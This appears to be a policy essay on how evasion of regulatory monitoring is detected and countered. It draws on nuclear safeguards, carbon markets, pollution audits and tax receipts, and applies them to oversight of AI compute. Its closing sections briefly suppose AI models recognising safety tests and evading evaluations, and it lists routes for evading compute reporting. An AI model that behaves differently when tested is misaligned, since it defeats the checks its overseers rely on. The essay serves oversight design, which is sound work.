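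Obeying the rules is worth 0, leaving aside false alarms. Suppose b is 1, the easiest path scores 4 and a harder one scores 8. With a 90 percent chance of detection, the easy path is worth 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8. If the harder path has only a 20 percent chance of detection, it is worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.2, which is more than obeying is worth. Raising that chance to 50 percent lowers the value to −0.25. An inspector with a limited budget should spend more on the harder path.

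The calculation needs a value for β, and nobody has a reliable one for secret sites. Listner and colleagues suggest several ways to estimate it. They concede that the simplest, which assumes that inspectors detect secret sites as often as cheating at declared ones, would be almost impossible to validate. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) found that estimates of how long a path would take are also uncertain and open to bias. The scores are best treated as a way to make experts state their assumptions so that others can challenge them.

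### What inspectors missed in Iraq

In the 1980s, the IAEA was already analysing how a state might divert or produce material, but only at facilities it inspected, and most of Iraq's weapons programme was elsewhere.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* reports that they had access to four locations on a site with hundreds of buildings. According to Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, the inspected areas made up little more than a quarter of the site. Dimitri Perricos led the first postwar inspection and, according to the Washington Institute, said his team found an area inspectors had never visited, where Iraq had done most of its secret development work.

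The team could look there because the United Nations Security Council had authorised it to inspect any suspected nuclear site. Iraq said the Tarmiya site made transformers, but inspectors noticed that its electricity supply was far larger than that work would explain. The site turned out to be a uranium enrichment plant. In July 1991 Iraq admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium. The earlier inspections could have been accurate about the four locations and still have missed all of this.

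The IAEA now distinguishes between whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. In 1992 its governing board reaffirmed that, in states that had agreed to full safeguards, the agency had the right to make sure all nuclear material was under inspection. A reform programme that began in 1993 led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and more places. States can refuse to sign it. In 2024 it was in force in 137 of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

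*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the same two questions for checking compliance with rules on large AI projects. A data centre can report its computing correctly while another data centre goes unreported. The comparison with nuclear inspection works better for chips than for what models can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that a nuclear inspector can count centrifuges and measure traces of material, but AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. An inspector judging a model's abilities may also need to be as capable as the developer.

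### Paying people to find the gaps

A regulator may miss weaknesses in a rule it has written. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) hired outside economists to examine its carbon market, in which companies buy and trade allowances to emit greenhouse gases. According to CARB's *Market Simulation Group*, the economists began in June 2012 by asking companies and others which rules might cause trouble, so that they could test those rules in simulations. Legal Planet's *Assessing California's Cap-and-Trade Design* (2012) reports that a UCLA team had already looked for ways to game the proposed market, drawing on earlier markets in Europe and the United States.

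According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014), the simulations suggested that allowance prices would usually stay near the minimum but might jump to the maximum, and that firms could build up excessive holdings. But the final report, *Report of the Market Simulation Group on Competitive Supply/Demand Balance* (Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, 2014), came out about 19 months after the first auction. A review that starts five months before launch is too late to change much of the design.

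California also shows that a regulator may know about a gap and leave it open. The market covers imported electricity, which makes "resource shuffling" possible. Suppose a company outside the state has a coal plant and a hydroelectric dam, and has been selling the coal power to California. It can start selling California the hydroelectric power and send the coal power to another state. California's recorded emissions fall, but the plants run as before. The regulator had banned resource shuffling, but in September 2012 the state's utilities asked for exceptions, and within months it had adopted 13 exemptions much like the ones they wanted, according to *California's carbon market is leaking*. A regulator could make known gaps harder to leave open by publishing the reviewers' findings and its reason for not closing any gap that remains.

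Reviewers could also compete. Shubik (2009), in *The “Unintended Consequences” Game*, proposed a $1 million prize for the lawyers who found the worst loophole in a major new law. Software might do some of the reviewing. Tax Notes (2022) described a proposed program that would compare draft tax laws, regulations and court opinions with existing law and flag possible tax shelters. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), OpenAI's o1-preview model invented a tax strategy that appeared to be new, although none of the models tested did so consistently. That model dates from 2024, so newer ones may be much better reviewers. Taxpayers can use these models too, so the government has a reason to look for loopholes first.

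### Trying the rule on some people first

Reviewers can identify a bypass route, but they can seldom say how many people will take it. A regulator can measure this in a pilot by comparing people under the rule with similar people who are not, as Norway's tax authority did with its randomly assigned visits to check staff registers.

Pilots can mislead when people can move between the two groups. Suppose two cloud companies have 100 large customers each, and only one company has to report them. If ten customers switch to the other company, the first has 90 and the second has 110, a gap of 20 even though only ten moved. Under a national rule, the second company would have to report them too, so the pilot would exaggerate how many customers a national rule would drive away.

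The government could avoid this by randomly choosing customers instead of cloud companies, and requiring every cloud company to report those customers. A chosen customer could then escape being reported only by a route that would still exist under the full rule. But there may be too few large AI customers for a reliable comparison. Introducing the duty in stages, as Peru did with electronic invoices, might be more practical.

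### Deciding in advance what to count

To measure displacement, meaning activity that moves elsewhere because of a rule, a regulator needs figures from the places people might go, starting before the rule takes effect. The Energy Institute at Haas, in Berkeley, came close to this for California's carbon market. It used electricity data from 2007, years before the market opened, to simulate how importers would respond to different versions of the rules. Legal Planet's *UC Berkeley report demonstrates need for strict resource shuffling rules in cap-and-trade* (2013) explains that the results favoured a high default emissions rate, about that of an average coal plant. With a low default, the owner of a dirty plant gains by not saying where the power came from. The blog's writer warned that conceptual problems made the results hard to apply to the real market, but the simulation still gave the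 regulator a prediction to compare with later imports.

Karnataka had no such plan when it sent its tax notices. Researchers looked for a return to cash only afterwards, and the withdrawal figures gave evidence both for and against it. Someone who picks a measure after seeing the figures can support either conclusion.

A regulator can prevent this by publishing the measure it will use before launch, along with the starting period, the comparison group and the result that would lead it to change the rule. Suppose the number of AI chips rented at home falls by 100,000 after a reporting duty takes effect. If rentals in nearby countries rise by 60,000 more than their earlier trend predicted, up to 60 percent of the fall may be displacement. That result will be harder for the regulator to dismiss if it has already promised to review the duty when displacement reaches 30 percent.

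### A duty to report large AI customers

Suppose a government wants to know about every large training run, so it requires cloud companies to report every customer that rents more than a set amount of AI compute in a year. A customer that wants to avoid being reported has five main options, and some of them are lawful.

| Alternative | Who would use it | Sign it would leave | Check that would see it |
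|---|---|---|---|
| Use its own chips | Large developers and governments | Chip deliveries and heavy power use | Chip makers' sales records, backed by energy data |
| Rent in another country | Companies with foreign branches | Faster growth in rentals where no duty applies | Regional totals and reports shared between governments |
| Divide rentals among several cloud companies | Developers that want to avoid attention | Accounts with the same owner or payer | One register that adds up rentals by owner |
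| Rent through a front company | Customers that face export controls | Rentals that don't fit the customer's business | Checks on ownership and payments |
| Stay just below the limit | Smaller developers avoiding paperwork | Many customers slightly under the limit | A yearly count of customers on each side of it |

The most important alternative may be for a company to use its own chips, which it can do without trying to evade anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that financial rules work through banks, but a developer using chips on its own premises has no such intermediary. The duty would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their compute, but would miss models that Google trains in its own data centres. The government could fix much of this in the draft by making companies report their own use too.

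How the routes rank depends on the customer, just as it depends on the state in the IAEA's method. A company that already owns enough chips can use them immediately at little extra cost. A start-up would need years and a great deal of money to build a data centre, so splitting its rentals would rank as more attractive. A government project might still choose to build one.

Ownership checks deserve priority because two of the five routes depend on hiding who the customer is, and the register can't add up rentals correctly without them. Chip sales records come next. They can reveal private data centres and show where chips are going abroad, but they help only with new chips, not undeclared ones. Counting customers near the limit takes little effort, since the cloud companies already have the figures.

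An employee might reveal any of the five routes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes whistleblowers among ten ways to check an agreement, and points to the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received $83 million, a fifth of the settlement. Wasil and colleagues stress that none of the ten methods is foolproof, and recommend combining them so that they cover each other's weaknesses. If sales records had a 50 percent chance of revealing a hidden data centre and an informant had an independent 20 percent chance, there would still be a 40 percent chance that both missed it.

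### Routes the designers dismiss

Designers can list every bypass route and still misjudge the risk if they rank a route last because they would never pay for it themselves. Iraq enriched uranium by a method that the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned for a cheaper one. Thorne disputed claims that the method was obsolete, arguing that modern computers and magnets could have improved it greatly and that its cost mattered little to a country that wasn't trying to save money. Designers could make the same mistake about a government that trains AI in secret.

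A list of bypass routes can't include techniques that nobody has invented yet. Repeating the analysis every year would help, as would keeping some checks that don't depend on a particular route, such as rewards for informants.

### How much to publish

An analysis of bypass routes could also help the people it is meant to stop. The IAEA publishes its method but keeps its plan for each state internal, so even that state can't read it. Bytchkov and Cooley object that nobody outside the agency has assessed whether the plans work as a result of this secrecy. They also worry that separate teams may judge similar states differently.

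Describing a bypass route in general terms probably reveals little, since a company that wants to avoid a cloud report will soon think of buying its own chips. Knowing which sites inspectors will visit, or how large a discrepancy they ignore, would help an evader much more. A regulator could publish the general routes and share the details with outside reviewers in confidence.

### When the checks drive people away

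Every check added to close a route also makes the monitored channel less attractive to honest users, and some will leave if the checks are more trouble than the channel is worth. The IAEA's agreements require it to limit routine inspections to the minimum that is still effective. States with very little nuclear material can have lighter checks, although the agency tightened that exemption in 2005, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Some governments still resist the Additional Protocol. Hiroshima for Peace quotes one statement calling it unacceptable to ask more of countries without nuclear weapons while those that have them fail to disarm.

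A cloud customer with nothing to hide may object to repeated questions about its owners and projects, or fear that a competitor will see the answers. If it buys its own chips instead, the government loses its record of that customer. A high reporting threshold would spare most customers, and a single report to one confidential register would burden them less than separate questions from every cloud company. The government could lower the threshold later if the yearly count showed customers clustering just below it.

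## Which countermeasures have reduced evasion?

Tax offices and pollution regulators have tried several ways to stop people from evading their monitoring, and researchers have checked some of the results against a second source. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial on AI chips or models. Whether a measure would work for AI depends on whether the conditions that made it work elsewhere also hold there.

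### Auditors the company doesn't choose

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an environmental auditor. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid 24,000 on average and some reports sold for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors probably didn't take all the readings they reported.

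Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement. They randomly selected about half of 473 plants, which for two years had to use auditors the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

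Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent back-checkers to plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the back-checkers' figure was 59 percent. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met a limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and were more truthful under the new ones, so the trial had not simply attracted more honest firms.

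The plants also cut their pollution by 28 percent, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest report posed little risk to a plant slightly above it.

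The trial tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show which rule mattered most. Reported pollution fell gradually during the first year and rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began. Duflo and colleagues attribute the fall to cleaner plants and the rise to the bonus, though some auditors may also have been growing more lenient until the bonus rewarded them for accuracy.

Gujarat's regulator approved the reform in 2012 but didn't put it into effect until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't pick them either. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

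Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. As in Gujarat's old system, each developer will choose and pay its auditor. The state could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, but this may work less well than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms to draw on in the trial's first year. If only three or four organisations can audit a leading AI developer, each will keep returning to the same companies and may hope to sell them other services.

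Back-checks also require something that two honest visitors would measure the same way, such as the number of chips or the total hours they have run. Visitors might reasonably disagree about whether a model is dangerous, which would make it hard to pay auditors for accuracy.

### Readings that go straight to the regulator

Chinese cities used to collect their own air pollution readings and pass them to the central government, which judged local officials partly on the results. In 2012 the government began connecting the monitors to a system that sent it the readings in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from before and after the change at 654 monitoring stations.

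Reported levels of PM10, a measure of particle pollution, immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre. That was 35 percent of the average level after the change, so the old figures had left out about a third of the pollution. The PM10 instruments were the same as before, and satellites detected no sudden change in the air. Reported levels were still higher 7 to 12 months later. Of the 74 cities that Greenstone and colleagues could examine individually, 33 had clearly under-reported. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to under-report more.

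Automatic transmission made it much harder for an official to delete a bad day's data or lower a reading before sending it. Cities also had to supply readings for at least 324 days a year, up from 60, and the system raised an alert when nearby stations' readings conflicted.

Some officials then interfered with the air at the sensors. They sprayed water near monitoring stations, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself. It assigned each firm cities in several distant provinces, partly to keep firms from growing close to local officials.

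*Strategic Capture of Monitors* describes how cities got around this by giving their monitoring firm other work, such as running extra stations in industrial zones. Before the reform, a city and a firm that did any business together had a 12.5 percent chance of a contract in a given quarter. After the reform, that chance rose by about 17 percentage points more for the firm that ran a city's monitors than for the other five firms. This extra increase came mainly from cities whose top official was still young enough to be promoted.

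After cities signed these contracts, reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not. Officials also penalised fewer polluters near the monitors, relative to those farther away. In the dirtier cities, the contracts cancelled between 65 and 130 percent of the average improvement from real-time monitoring, according to a rough estimate that combines results from two studies. The cities that signed may also have differed from the others in other ways.

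Cloud companies could similarly send chip-use records directly to a regulator, which would make the records harder to edit beforehand. The regulator would still have to trust the equipment that produces the records, which sits in a building the company controls. China's experience also suggests that whoever runs a monitor should have no other business with those being monitored. Nvidia's location checks don't meet that condition, because Nvidia runs them on its own customers.

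Accurate records also need consequences attached to them. In Surat, Gujarat, 344 factories had monitors that sent live readings of their particle emissions. Half of the factories, chosen at random, joined a market for pollution permits. J-PAL reports that these factories cut emissions by 20 to 30 percent relative to the others, which had the same kind of monitors but stayed under the old rules.

### Rewarding customers for a receipt

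In October 2007 the Brazilian state of São Paulo began paying shoppers for asking for receipts. Those who gave their taxpayer number at the till shared 30 percent of the tax the shop paid that month, which came to about 1 percent of what they spent. From late 2008 they also earned a ticket in a monthly lottery for every $50 they spent. Shoppers could check online whether the shop had reported a sale, complain if it hadn't, and receive part of any fine.

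*Consumers as Tax Auditors* (Naritomi 2019) compared retailers with wholesalers, as the Uruguay study did. Declared sales in the two groups had moved together before the programme. Over the next four years, the programme raised retailers' declared sales by at least 21 percent. Retailers also declared more expenses, but these offset only part of the gain, and the state's tax revenue was 9.3 percent higher even after paying the rewards.

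São Paulo rewarded customers for getting a receipt, however they paid. To hide a sale, a shop had to offer the customer a discount that matched the reward and trust them not to report it. Naritomi found larger effects in trades with many customers and small purchases, where a shop would have to make that offer most often. Uruguay's discounts, which rewarded only electronic payment, captured far fewer hidden sales.

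The lottery may have made the reward harder to match. Over the next six months, shoppers who won $5 asked for receipts on about $16 more in purchases than people who had held the same number of tickets and won nothing. Winning had not changed their odds of winning again, so some may have overestimated their chances.

A reward programme can lose money because the government also pays for sales that shops would have declared anyway. If it gives back a share α of the tax on every sale, the tax collected has to increase by more than

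α / (1 − α)

for the government to come out ahead. At 30 percent, that is an increase of 43 percent. São Paulo needed less, partly because many shoppers never opened the online account required to collect their rewards. Naritomi describes the evidence from similar programmes elsewhere as mixed.

Chip makers could reserve repairs, software updates or faster delivery for buyers who keep their chips registered. Someone buying used chips would then want proof of registration, much as shoppers in São Paulo wanted a receipt. This could retain companies that might otherwise leave the register to save trouble. It would do little about buyers who can't get the chips legally, because they can't register them either.

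### Paying people to report what they know

Shoppers in São Paulo also acted as informants, filing about 1.15 million complaints against firms by the end of 2011. After receiving its first complaint, a firm issued 7 percent more receipts and declared 3 percent more revenue than similar firms. Naritomi couldn't see which complaints led to a fine, so the increase may reflect punishment as well as fear of further complaints.

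The evidence on rewards for employees is less direct. Naritomi cites research on American corporate fraud which found that money and access to information are both important in encouraging people to report it. The American securities regulator's payments to informants show that informants help to win cases, but not how much fraud the rewards prevent or how many informants would have come forward without them.

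A large secret training run would need engineers, electricity and a lot of hardware, so many people might notice some part of it. Whistleblower protections such as California's limit what employees lose by speaking up, but they may not make up for a damaged career in a small industry.

Rewarding informants with a share of the fine could reduce evasion if the fine is large enough. Under the EU's maximum fine, an AI developer with annual sales of $10 billion would pay $300 million, and an informant who received a tenth of that would get $30 million. Rewards are less likely to work on a secret government project, where an informant might go to prison and nobody would pay a fine.

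### Arriving without notice

Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, while the back-checkers arrived unannounced. Under the old rules, the auditors' readings were 29 percentage points more likely than the back-checkers' to be within the limit. Under the new rules, the gap was about 5 points, and some of that probably came from auditors who were still reporting falsely. Advance notice therefore seems to have contributed much less to the original gap than invented readings did.

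Advance notice may matter more where people can prepare easily, as they apparently did near American air monitors that ran on a published schedule. Norway's unannounced visits to check staff registers raised reported wages, but the comparison firms received no visits, so the result doesn't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of inspection. A better test would randomly choose which sites get a warning before an inspection.

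Adding inspections may not make up for poor ones. The Gujarat researchers also studied extra inspections, and according to their grant summary on Grantome, the improvements were costly because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

Cost is less of a problem with only a few hundred large data centres to visit. Inspectors would need the right to enter at short notice, and the evidence would have to last until they arrived. An owner can't remove thousands of servers in an afternoon, but can stop a training run in seconds. Surprise visits are therefore better at finding undeclared chips than at showing how chips were used, unless the site keeps records that its owner can't alter.

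A surprise test of a model is one that neither the developer nor the model can recognise. On-road emissions tests apply the same idea to cars. An evaluator could draw realistic tasks from everyday use and change them often, but would have to keep them from the developer.

### What the gains cost and how long they lasted

| Measure | Known cost | How long researchers followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors in Gujarat | About $420 more per audit than plants had been paying, plus back-checks | Two years of audits and a survey six months later |
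| Automatic air monitors in China | More than 2 billion yuan (about $300 million), mostly for equipment to measure other pollutants | Up to a year after the change |
| Receipt rewards in São Paulo | $1.1 billion in rewards by the end of 2011 | About four years |

The costs are not directly comparable, because São Paulo's rewards went back to its own residents, while China and Gujarat paid for equipment and labour. The assigned auditors look cheap for what they achieved, but the trial was too short to show whether plants would eventually win them over.

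The gains in São Paulo grew over four years, while Chinese cities undermined their monitors within about three years of the 2016 reform. One likely reason is that a São Paulo shop would have needed the cooperation of thousands of customers to evade oversight, whereas a Chinese city needed only one contractor.

AI monitoring is closer to the Chinese case, since it would probably rely on a small number of auditors, cloud companies and chip makers. Regulators could rotate the auditors and ban them from doing other work for the companies they audit. Regulators would also need a separate source of data, like the satellites in China, to notice if the auditors had become too friendly with those companies.

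### When a second check adds little

Suppose two checks each miss 20 percent of violations. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one check makes a miss by the other no more likely, both miss

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 percent of violations.

If one trick defeats both checks, they can miss the same 20 percent, and the second check adds nothing. Most pairs of checks are probably somewhere in between. If r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones, the share that both miss is

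0.04 + 0.16r

With a correlation of 0.5, that is 12 percent, three times as much as with independent checks.

Replica servers with copied labels can defeat both a server count and a serial number check. A ping-based location check is more independent because a replica can't answer it. Similarly, a cloud company's records of chip use and its own power readings could both be false if the same manager controls them, so power figures from the electricity supplier would be a better second source.

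Two sources can also share errors in less obvious ways. Some of the most detailed satellite maps of China's air pollution use readings from ground monitors to improve their estimates, so a false reading on the ground could carry over into the map. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* avoided these maps for that reason. Two safety tests from different organisations could likewise fail together if a model recognises both as tests.

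Regulators can measure how much two checks' misses overlap by secretly staging violations. If each check misses 20 of 100 staged violations, and 15 of those misses are the same, adding the second check reduces the misses only from 20 to 15, and the correlation between the two checks' misses is about 0.7. The overlap could be larger in practice, because the trial includes only tricks the regulator has thought of, while a determined evader will look for one that defeats both checks.
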